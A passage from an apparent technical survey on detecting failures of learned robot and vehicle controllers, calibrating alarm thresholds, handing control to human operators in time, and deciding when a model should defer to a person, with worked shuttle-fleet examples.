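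*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no failed runs for training and estimates a simpler quantity, the share of the task that remains. In a successful run of length *T*, this share at time *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*. A linear probe predicts the share from the activations, and the monitor compares the prediction with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length. For example, if successful runs take 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates 60 percent at that point, the robot is 35 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds its threshold.

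They compared the families on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, and half of the runs failed. The last column gives the results on tasks that were not in the monitor's training data.

| Monitor | What it uses | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network distillation | Novelty of camera images | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FAIL-Detect | Novelty of activations | 0.90 | 0.63 |
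| STAC | Consistency of successive plans | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Activations, trained with failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | Activations, trained on successes | 0.91 | 0.90 |

This is a robotic example of the problem Guérin and colleagues described. Every new task looks unfamiliar, whether the robot performs it well or badly, so novelty scores are much less useful on new tasks. Detectors that look for failure or stalled progress are barely affected. The STAC result is less general than it looks, since in *SAFE* the method scored 0.85 on unseen tasks with one robot model and 0.48 with another.

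AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, but an operator must choose one. At a threshold where 5 percent of successful runs raised a false alarm, the simpler version of SAFE detected 77 percent of failures by the end of the run, and the progress probe detected 64 percent. Neither detected any failures in the first quarter of the run, which matters for handover timing.

The progress probe's results call for caution. Its score includes elapsed time, and *SAFE* warns that in one common simulator, successful runs stop early and failed runs continue to the time limit, so elapsed time alone could appear to detect failures perfectly. Elapsed time alone would have been a useful baseline. On a real arm, the probe scored 0.81 on unseen tasks and SAFE's two versions scored 0.60 and 0.51, but these figures come from 120 runs. One per-task figure also looks wrong. For pouring coffee beans,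 Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe scored 0.26 when its training included the task and 0.84 when it did not. The lower figure may be a misprint for 0.62, which would make their reported average correct.

### Setting the alarm threshold

All these monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. *Split conformal calibration* is a way to do this that limits false alarms without any assumption about the shape of the scores. The designers hold back *n* safe runs that they did not use to train the monitor, and compute a score for each. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, calculate

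*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest of the *n* scores.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that the next safe run comes from the same conditions as the held-back ones, so that all *n* + 1 scores are equally likely to fall in any order. Statisticians call such scores *exchangeable*. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above *k*, and the probability of that is

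(*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 99 held-back runs and α at 5 percent, *k* is 95. The new run raises a false alarm only if it ranks among the top five of 100.

For a score that changes during a run, FAIL-Detect and SAFE use a version with a moving threshold. Roughly, this version reduces each run to one number, the largest amount by which the run's score exceeded the usual level for that moment, and applies the same argument to that number. The guarantee then covers the whole run.

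The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it. It also requires a lot of data when α is small. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent takes at least 999 held-back scores, which should come from many different days because successive checks on one drive are nearly identical.

The main weakness is the assumption that conditions stay the same. Suppose the shuttle monitor's scores on safe scenes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.09 then gives false alarms on 0.1 percent of checks. If failures score 4.74 on average, with the same spread, the monitor detects 95 percent of them. If rain raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate becomes 1.8 percent, and the fleet's 72,000 checks an hour produce about 1,300 false alarms. These would be a nuisance, but the control room would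 notice the change. Fog might lower every score by 1, because it hides the details to which the monitor reacts. Detection would then fall from 95 to 74 percent and false alarms would almost disappear, so the control room would see only an unusually low number of alarms.

Xu and colleagues set thresholds for a real robot under ordinary conditions, then gave it a green towel where it had trained with white and grey ones, or a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Most of the scores they tried then detected failures less well, at times because the monitor flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. They note that many of those successes were slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. In simulation, the old thresholds still worked well when a camera was moved by 10 cm in the middle of a run. Setting a new threshold from successes in the new conditions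 helped on the real robot, but someone must first know that conditions have changed and collect those runs. On three of five benchmarks in *SAFE*, false alarms on unseen tasks also exceeded the rate that the calibration was supposed to guarantee.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare SAFE's detector for changed conditions. They disturbed the robot's work with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, and used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold. On a real arm under new conditions, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

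A detector that labelled every run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, because about 60 percent of the test runs failed. With the first model, the improved detector scored lower than that. The comparison is a little harsh, since the scores are averaged over nine thresholds, some of them strict. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the guarantee, and that the detector may still fail under disturbances unlike those they tried. The method still seems worth using, which for the shuttle fleet would mean calibrating on staged runs with hoses, cones and dirty lenses as well as on ordinary traffic.

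### Alarms when failures are rare

Even a monitor whose threshold holds perfectly can produce mostly false alarms. In the shuttle fleet, one check in 36,000 coincides with a failure. Suppose the monitor detects 95 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other checks, which would be excellent by the standards of the robot detectors. In an hour, the fleet has:

- 72,000 checks, of which 2 coincide with a failure;
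- 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 real alarms;
- 0.001 × 71,998 = 72 false alarms.

That makes about 74 alarms an hour, of which 1.9, or 2.6 percent, are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single alarm:

P(failure | alarm) = (0.95 × 1/36,000) / (0.95 × 1/36,000 + 0.001 × 35,999/36,000) ≈ 0.026

An operator would deal with about 38 false alarms for each real one. The three operators can answer 180 requests an hour, so on average they have time for all 74. The greater danger is that an operator who has dealt with false alarms all morning presses "proceed" out of habit when the hose comes up. The monitor also misses one failure every ten hours.

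This problem doesn't show up in published test results, because researchers usually test on runs of which about half fail. On such a test set, a detector that catches 77 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 5 percent of good runs, as SAFE did in simulation, would be right 94 percent of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose a shuttle monitor did equally well per trip, and the fleet made 600 trips an hour, each lasting 20 minutes, of which two failed. The monitor would raise about 30 false alarms and 1.5 real ones an hour, so only 5 percent of its alarms would be real, because failures are much rarer than in the test set.

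Even if the monitor caught every failure, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 2.6 to 2.7 percent. False alarms would have to become 38 times rarer for half of all alarms to be real. A second check that runs only after an alarm could provide part of that reduction. If a laser comparison dismissed 90 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the real ones, about nine alarms an hour would reach the operators, and 19 percent of them would be real. However, overall detection would fall from 95 to about 86 percent.

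This calculation assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently, which is probably untrue if both use the camera. The simpler method of waiting for two alarms in a row has a similar problem, because a puddle that causes a false alarm may still be in view at the next check. Waiting also delays the alarm by 10 seconds. How many false alarms are worth accepting for one extra detection depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

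### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm can trigger an automatic switch to a backup controller instead of alerting a person. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Grosvenor and colleagues trace to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex controller that no one has been able to verify runs the system during normal operation. A decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when the system approaches the edge of its safe range. Engineers have since applied the idea, under the name *runtime assurance*, to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. The monitor and safe controller in the TaxiNet experiment had the same structure.

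The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still rescue the situation. For a shuttle whose simple controller does nothing but brake, the learned controller may continue only as long as

*d* > *v* Δ*t* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, *v* the speed, Δ*t* the time until the next check and *a* the braking rate. At 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, and a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 21 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, it has to switch at about 22 metres. With the existing monitor's 10-second interval, it would have to switch at about 133 metres, and braking for everything within that distance would make city driving impossible. An operator who needs a minute would have to receive the request almost 700 metres before the obstacle. So for a hose that comes into view at 30 metres, braking automatically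 is the only option that works.

The rule is simple enough to verify, but the value of *d* must come from a different sensor than the camera whose model misclassified the hose as a shadow. The software must also be different, because copies of the same program share the same faults.

Distance is also easier to measure than intention. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in which a monitor has to estimate the probability of a coming safety violation from noisy observations. For example, a vehicle on the ground might move into the path of a landing aircraft. The method learns a range for each probability instead of a single value, and uses the worst case in the range. Suppose the chance that a parked van pulls out in front of the shuttle is between 10 and 30 percent, and that half of such moves would lead to a collision.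 The risk is then between 5 and 15 percent. A module that switches at 10 percent would brake, because it uses the upper figure. This caution reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms.

False alarms often do less harm when they go to an automatic controller than when they go to a person. If the shuttle monitor's 72 false alarms an hour only made a shuttle slow down and check again, each shuttle would slow down needlessly about once every three hours. Passengers would hardly notice, and operators would not learn to ignore alarms. But if a false alarm made a shuttle brake hard in dense traffic, a driver behind might not stop in time.

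As Bainbridge argued for process plants, an automatic response is better when the danger develops too fast for a person to handle and a simple action is safe. But an immediate stop can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety. Such a robot needs a fallback designed for its task, such as lowering the load first, just as an aircraft's simple controller has to keep the aircraft flying.

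A person is more useful when the scene is hard to understand, for instance when a police officer waves the shuttle through a red light, a gesture no simple controller can interpret. Even then, according to the same survey, human intervention protects little if the alarm comes late or the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. A well-designed shuttle would use both a simple controller and an operator. The controller brakes for the hose within a fraction of a second, and the operator then has a minute to work out whether the shuttle should wait, turn round or follow the firefighter who is pointing at a side street.

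## Predicting failure early enough for a handover

A shuttle that has stopped in front of a hose can wait a minute for its operator, but a system driving a car on a motorway or flying an aircraft in cruise has to warn the person while it can still control the vehicle. The warning has to come early enough for people to take over, and researchers have measured many times how long they need. It is much less certain whether a system can predict its own failure that early.

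### The time budget

The lead time for a handover has five parts:

*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(alert) + *t*(control) + *t*(understand) + *t*(manoeuvre)

In a handover, the monitor takes time to detect the problem, and the person then needs time to look up, get their hands and feet on the controls, understand the scene and complete the manoeuvre.

*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident research organisation (UDV), gives figures for the three middle parts. UDV tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. After a very distracting drive, 90 percent of them had looked at the road again within 3 to 4 seconds and had their hands and feet on the controls within 6 to 7 seconds. They needed 12 to 15 seconds for a first glance at the mirror and the speedometer. The table uses the upper figures, an assumed one second for detection and five for a lane change, and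 a speed of 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second.

| Stage | Added time | Total time | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor detects the problem | 1 s | 1 s | 36 m |
| Driver looks at the road | 4 s | 5 s | 181 m |
| Hands and feet are on the controls | 3 s | 8 s | 289 m |
| Driver has checked mirror and speedometer | 8 s | 16 s | 578 m |
| Car has changed lane | 5 s | 21 s | 758 m |

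After ten seconds the car has covered 361 metres, and a slow driver is holding the wheel but has not yet looked in the mirror. The distance allowed for a handover is approximate, because some drivers brake before they understand the scene and need less, the slowest tenth need more than the table allows, and a glance at the mirror is only a rough sign of understanding. But 758 metres is well beyond the distance at which a car's sensors can normally identify an obstacle, so a warning that early has to come from a map, a message from the road authority or a forecast.

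### How quickly people take control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from the request, or from the event that made a take-over necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

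The range is so wide partly because people use the time they have. The longest mean take-over time came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In experiments that compared large and small time budgets, drivers with the larger budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Take-over time therefore reflects how urgent the situation seemed as well as how fast the driver could have taken over. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, while age had no consistent effect.

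Drivers were also a second faster at their second take-over than at their first. This matters because participants in these experiments expect a request within minutes, unlike the owner of a Level 3 car. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that appeared to drive itself through real traffic jams. The assessors were allowed to stop watching the road but generally stayed attentive. They are not typical drivers, but other people who know they are in an experiment may well behave the same way.

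Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated a mean take-over time of just 1.14 seconds from data reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably testers whose job was to watch the road.

Averages are the wrong figures for setting a time budget because a few people take much longer than the rest. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) covers 97 drivers in two simulators who watched films, read, ate or did puzzles until the car asked them to take over. Mean times to take hold of the controls were between about 3 and 5 seconds, but some drivers took more than 10. At the larger site, people playing a game on a handheld phone averaged 4.58 seconds, with a standard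 deviation of 3.18. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for human response times, about 6 percent would need more than 10 seconds just to take hold of the controls.

### How long until they drive well

Touching the wheel is a poor sign of readiness. At the larger British site, only 12 percent of people playing the phone game had fully stopped and put the phone away when they took over. More than 90 percent of magazine readers at both sites had put the magazine away. After the takeover request, participants rarely checked their mirrors and looked mostly at the road and the speedometer.

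At the smaller site, 83 percent of drivers playing the phone game put the phone away, a very different result from the larger site. Drivers there had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, while at the larger site any touch of the wheel or pedals counted as a take-over. Having to say they were ready may have made people put the phone down first, adding about 0.7 seconds. Because the smaller site had only 24 people and the simulators differed in other ways, this is only a promising idea, but it would be easy to test.

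Other measurements suggest that recovery takes much longer than 2.7 seconds. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving. That is closer to the 27 seconds that Saghafian and colleagues cite for recovering from a secondary task.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 take-overs on real roads by 364 drivers supervising Level 2 systems. One of its measures is *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the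 driver braked, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This shows that danger often peaks after the handover, even for people who were supposed to be watching. A car that switches off its collision protection along with its automation would therefore often remove that protection just before the danger peaks. The result doesn't show that the drivers performed badly, because the sample contains only closing gaps, and a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect.

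*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews studies in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings got their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not reliably brake or steer better. Mental load and stress appeared to matter more than awareness. A few extra seconds of warning may therefore help partly because the driver is less rushed.

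Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the driver's take-over time plus a buffer. In the studies they reviewed, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left a further 6 seconds on average. The true requirement is probably larger. In eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers tested, so they could not tell whether drivers needed more time.

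### Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had no lead time. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. An alarm sounded only at that moment. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. In less than a minute it was on the edge of a stall. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

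The pilots were trained, and one of them had his hands on the controls within seconds. By the measure most take-over studies use, the handover was a success. But the crew never reached the fourth stage of the time budget, understanding, although they had several times longer for it than a driver gets on a motorway. They had to work out what was wrong while flying by hand at high altitude, with instruments they had reason to distrust.

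An earlier warning would have been difficult because the probes iced over quickly, but a more gradual handover might have been possible. The autopilot could have announced that the airspeed was unreliable and held the existing pitch and engine power while the crew assessed the situation, which is roughly what the pilots' own procedure called for. It is impossible to know whether this would have saved the aircraft, but the crew would at least not have had to diagnose the problem and fly the aircraft at the same time.

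### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires cars with Level 3 lane keeping to keep driving while the driver prepares to take over. It covers systems for motorways and similar roads. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. A UN treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, put forward a further supplement for a vote in June 2026.

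The regulation calls the warning a *transition demand*. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop by itself before the event. For an unplanned one, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must issue the demand on detecting the event. It must immediately switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, its own controlled stop. It must wait until at least 10 seconds after the demand began to start this manoeuvre, unless something has failed severely.

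This rule requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds, though people often summarise it as a deadline for the driver to take over. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during the wait. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. For a planned event at that speed, the demand therefore has to come at least 524 metres ahead, unless the car slows down while it waits.

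An obstacle that the car first detects at 200 metres is 5.5 seconds away, and many distracted drivers would not have their hands on the wheel by the time the car reached it. The regulation requires the car to manage every situation while the automated system is active, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent, so it does not rely on these drivers to react in time. This is the right division of work, since the car handles the next few seconds and the driver handles what follows. However, both the demand that the driver take over and the emergency braking depend on detection, so an obstacle that the car mistakes for a shadow triggers neither.

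The test for returning control to the driver is also fairly weak. During a transition demand, the system may switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors. In UDV's experiment, most drivers reached roughly that point in 6 to 7 seconds, well before they checked the mirror and speedometer.

The regulation now applies to fewer new cars than its drafters probably expected. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though development continues. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes both Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 for now. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) that Stellantis shelved its system before selling it, and cites an analyst firm that blames high costs,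 a narrow range of permitted conditions and too little use. All three companies have turned to more capable Level 2 systems. A driver who is watching the road needs less time to take over, but Bainbridge thought this kind of monitoring was impossible.

### How systems forecast failure

Most monitors that compare inputs, plans or activations detect trouble that has already begun. Handing over before a failure requires predicting it, and engineers have tried three main ways to do this.

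One approach is to learn from past mistakes and interventions. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based driving model and recorded where its choices differed from those of human drivers. They then trained a second model to predict the size of that difference from the scene, so that a car could warn its driver of places it was likely to handle poorly. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained their predictor on recordings of the moments before earlier disengagements. Their method can work without access to the driving system's internals.

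Not every intervention indicates a failure, since drivers also take over to turn off the road, change lanes or stop at a red light. When Wang and Zhou removed these and other unclear cases by hand, only 6,206 of their 16,446 take-overs remained. A model trained on the full set would largely learn to predict exits and junctions. In 65.6 percent of the take-overs with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged, so a forecaster trained on the last second before disengagement could score very well by detecting a foot on the brake. The data also omit dangers that drivers failed to notice, because these led to no intervention.

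The system can avoid some of these problems by simulating the next few seconds from the current positions and speeds and checking whether the result is safe. Wang and Zhou used a version of this to compare the automation with a human driver. They fitted a model of braking to what drivers did after taking over. The model depends mainly on *looming*, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap, which is 0.17 per second in the example of the 30-metre gap. For the period before the take-over, they simulated one second of human driving from the same starting point as the automated car. When the automated car produced more looming than the simulated human, a disengagement was more likely to follow.

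This result is useful because it suggests that drivers react when a car brakes later than they would. It is not yet a working alarm, because the one-second simulation used the recorded movement of the vehicle ahead, which a car on the road would have to predict. Wang and Zhou tested such predictions for the period after take-over. Over five seconds, the median error in the gap rose from 1.34 metres with the recorded movement to 1.84 metres with a predicted one. That is quite accurate, but five seconds is only about a quarter of the 21-second budget.

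The third approach is to follow a trend in the model's uncertainty. Suppose the five versions of the shuttle's camera model disagree more and more as fog thickens. On three checks 10 seconds apart, the disagreement score is 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the model becomes unreliable at 0.50. The score is rising by 0.005 per second, so the shuttle has about 40 seconds left.

But suppose each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the slope, calculated from the first and last scores, is then

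0.05 × √2 / 20 ≈ 0.0035 per second

The true slope could easily be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0085, so failure could be anywhere from 23 seconds to more than two minutes away. The remote operator needs about 70 seconds, including the wait for the next check, so we can't tell from the forecast whether there is time to ask. More checks would narrow the range, but each one takes 10 seconds from the warning time. The forecast also can't predict a failure caused by a hose around the next corner, because the hose produces no trend beforehand.

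Recent results with robot arms show that most warnings still give little notice. In the 2026 comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues, even the better detectors caught nothing in the first quarter of a run and mostly recognised failures already in progress. That is good enough when a robot drops a towel, because someone can pick it up.

### Why longer warnings bring more false alarms

The earlier a system tries to predict a failure, the more the situation resembles ordinary ones that turn out well. A person about to step in front of a shuttle looks quite distinctive one second beforehand, but twenty seconds earlier they are one of many people on the pavement, nearly all of whom will stay there.

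In the bell-curve example for the shuttle monitor, the average scores for safe scenes and failures were 4.74 standard deviations apart. Suppose that gap shrinks by one standard deviation for every 10 seconds of extra warning. The designers can then lower the threshold to keep detecting 95 percent of failures, which causes more false alarms, or leave it alone to keep false alarms at 72 an hour, which misses more failures.

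| Extra warning | False alarms per hour if detection stays at 95% | Failures detected if false alarms stay at 72 per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72 | 95% |
| 10 seconds | 1,300 | 74% |
| 20 seconds | 9,900 | 36% |

The three operators can answer 180 requests an hour, so even 10 extra seconds of warning would overwhelm them unless the shuttles detected about a fifth fewer failures. The rate at which the gap shrinks is invented, and the real rate could be slower. A planned road closure is as certain an hour ahead as a minute ahead, but for most failures, some of the causes have not happened yet when the forecast is due, and even a better monitor cannot detect those causes.

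Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake a correct early request for a false alarm, presumably because they saw nothing wrong yet. They conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long. The evidence that long time budgets make outcomes worse is thinner, and one study they cite found that older drivers preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

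It helps if the first response to a predicted failure is mild. On a weak forecast, a car could slow from 130 to 80 km/h before requesting a handover. It would then travel 467 metres instead of 758 in the 21 seconds budgeted, and a false alarm would delay the passengers only slightly. The car could reserve the formal request for a stronger forecast.

### A limited budget of attention

The clearest attempt to score this trade-off is a power grid competition described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). Programs called agents ran a simulated grid and had to warn an operator before they lost control of it. The competition attracted 100 participants.

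Each agent ran the grid for up to a week of simulated time, in five-minute steps. The final test had 24 such weeks. The agent could switch lines, reconfigure substations or change how much the power plants produced. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically, which could overload other lines. The week ended early if any customers lost power.

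The agent could raise an alarm at any step and had to name one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. An agent that used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator needs time to study the problem, while an alarm more than an hour ahead is too vague.

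A week without a blackout earned 100 points for alarms, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. If an agent raised a valid alarm *t* minutes before a blackout, it received

*S* = 100 × (1 − ((35 − *t*) / 25)²) × *F*

where *F* was 1 for the right area and about two-thirds for a wrong one. The paper prints this formula without the square, but the scores it lists fit only the squared version. An alarm 20 minutes ahead thus earned 64 points with the right area and 43 with a wrong one. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total and the cost of running the grid 70 percent.

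A false alarm did not directly lower the agent's score, but it could leave the agent unable to warn of a real blackout later. This is a sensible way to represent a busy operator, though the operator existed only in the scoring rule, and no human received an alarm or tried to save the grid in 35 minutes.

The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks and had blackouts in the other eight. The winner gave valid warning of five of its blackouts, and the runner-up of four. The winner also used less attention, raising 0.63 alarms a day compared with the runner-up's 0.78. It searched up to four steps ahead for a series of actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more quickly to any overload, and spent 10 percent of the time without enough budget for an alarm, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

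These results are weaker than they look. The winner ran the grid for about 130 simulated days, so it must have raised roughly 80 alarms to give warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, since the agent could have prevented a blackout after raising them. Judging by the scores, only one of the two agents' nine valid warnings named the right area. Luck also helped in two of the weeks, when both agents had run out of alarm budget and their last alarm fell at about the right time. Marot and colleagues think the agents would have sent more alarms if they had had budget left.

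The winner raised an alarm before all three of the blackouts it missed, but only 10 minutes ahead, which was too late to count. Late alarms often followed random attacks on high-voltage lines, which nobody can forecast.

Simulating the loss of a power line before it happens can help predict blackouts. In a separate experiment, Marot and colleagues gave two agents a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. One agent took no action to protect the grid, and the other was a capable controller that simulated its options. Over 24 monthly scenarios that all ended in blackouts, the rule gave successful warning of 14 blackouts for the passive agent and 10 for the capable one. The team then added a check that simulated the loss of each line an opponent might attack and raised an alarm if the loss would cause a serious overload. Successful warnings rose to 21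 for the passive agent but only to 13 for the capable one.

The capable agent's failures were harder to forecast because it solved the easy problems itself. Overloads that made failure certain for the passive agent were often false alarms for the capable one, and its remaining failures had complicated causes. The same could happen to the shuttle fleet if its engineers improve the camera model until it recognises most hoses. A forecaster trained on the old model's failures would keep warning about hoses, and the engineers would have to find out again what the new model gets wrong.

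## Deciding whether to hand over to a human

Even with an early warning, handing over may not be the better choice, because the operator can also be wrong and each request takes up the operator's time, which another vehicle may need. A simple way to decide is to compare the expected losses from handing over and from leaving the system in control.

### A cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the machine's own action is harmful, *q* the chance that the human's decision is, *L* the loss if harm occurs, and *c* the cost of asking. The expected loss is *pL* if the machine acts and *qL* + *c* if it hands over. Handing over is therefore better when

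(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

For the shuttle fleet, suppose *L* is 10,000, *q* is 0.02 and *c* is 50. The threshold is then 0.025, or 2.5 percent, so an alarm that is right 2.6 percent of the time barely justifies a call. The fleet's 74 alarms an hour would cost about 19,000 if the shuttles drove on, and about 18,500 if operators handled every one. The requests account for 3,700 of that 18,500, and operators' mistakes account for the other 14,800. Nearly all of those mistakes would be on false alarms, where the shuttle was right. Halving the operators' error rate would therefore save four times as much as halving the cost of a request.

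If haste raises *q* to 0.10, the threshold becomes 0.105. Sending all 74 alarms to hurried operators would cost about 78,000 an hour, four times as much as ignoring the alarms. Frequent requests also cause haste, so designers have to estimate *q* at the workload their threshold would create.

The rule compares only two options, but many machines can also stop. Suppose an alarm has a 9 percent chance of being right, and stopping carries a loss of 80 from the delay and the risk that someone drives into the back of the shuttle. Once the shuttle has stopped, the operator can decide without rushing.

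| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttle drives on | 0.09 × 10,000 | 900 |
| Hurried operator decides | 0.10 × 10,000 + 50 | 1,050 |
| Shuttle stops, then operator decides | 80 + 0.02 × 10,000 + 50 | 330 |

Under the rule, the shuttle would drive on if it had only the first two options. An aircraft has no equivalent of the option in the third row, so its designers have to worry more about *q*.

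### From the reject option to learning to defer

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. In Chow's model, a classifier may decline to answer, and the penalty for declining is a fixed fraction *d* of the penalty for an error. The best rule is to answer only when the most likely category has a probability of at least 1 − *d*. In the shuttle example, *d* is 0.025, so the model would have to be 97.5 percent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires knowing only whether the probability reaches the threshold, not its exact value. If the threshold is 80 percent, the classifier should answer whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent.

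*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction. Ambiguity means that several answers fit the input, as when a shape at dusk could be a cyclist or a pedestrian. Novelty means that the input is unlike the training data. Chow's rule is reliable only for ambiguity.

Using a fixed penalty for refusal also means assuming that the human is equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the penalty with the human's expected loss on the case at hand, and calls the result *learning to defer*. In the paper's example, a model often misses melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would refer those patients to a doctor. If the doctor misses even more of them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that the two approaches are equivalent when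 the human's loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the referral rule together. They give the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary categories. For each training example, the quantity to minimise is

−log *s*(right answer) − *m* × log *s*(defer)

where *s* is the softmax share of an output, and *m* is 1 if the human got that example right and 0 otherwise. When the human was wrong, only a larger share for the right answer lowers the total. When the human was right, a larger share for "defer" lowers it too. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution defers whenever the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. This is the cost rule with *c* set to zero, and their framework allows a cost for asking as well.

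Training both together helps most when data are scarce, because the model does not need to learn the cases that the human handles well. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten image categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training produced the right final answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when separate models estimated the classifier's and the expert's confidence.

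Another test used real people's labels to simulate an average annotator, who alone was right on 95.2 percent of images. The separately trained system scored 95.1 percent, so it added nothing, while the jointly trained system scored 96.3 percent. However, the joint system deferred 48 percent of images to the annotator, and the separate one only 21 percent. The extra requests are worthwhile only if an error is at least 23 times as bad as a request. In the shuttle example an error is 200 times as bad, but a company that sorts holiday photographs might reasonably choose the separately trained system.

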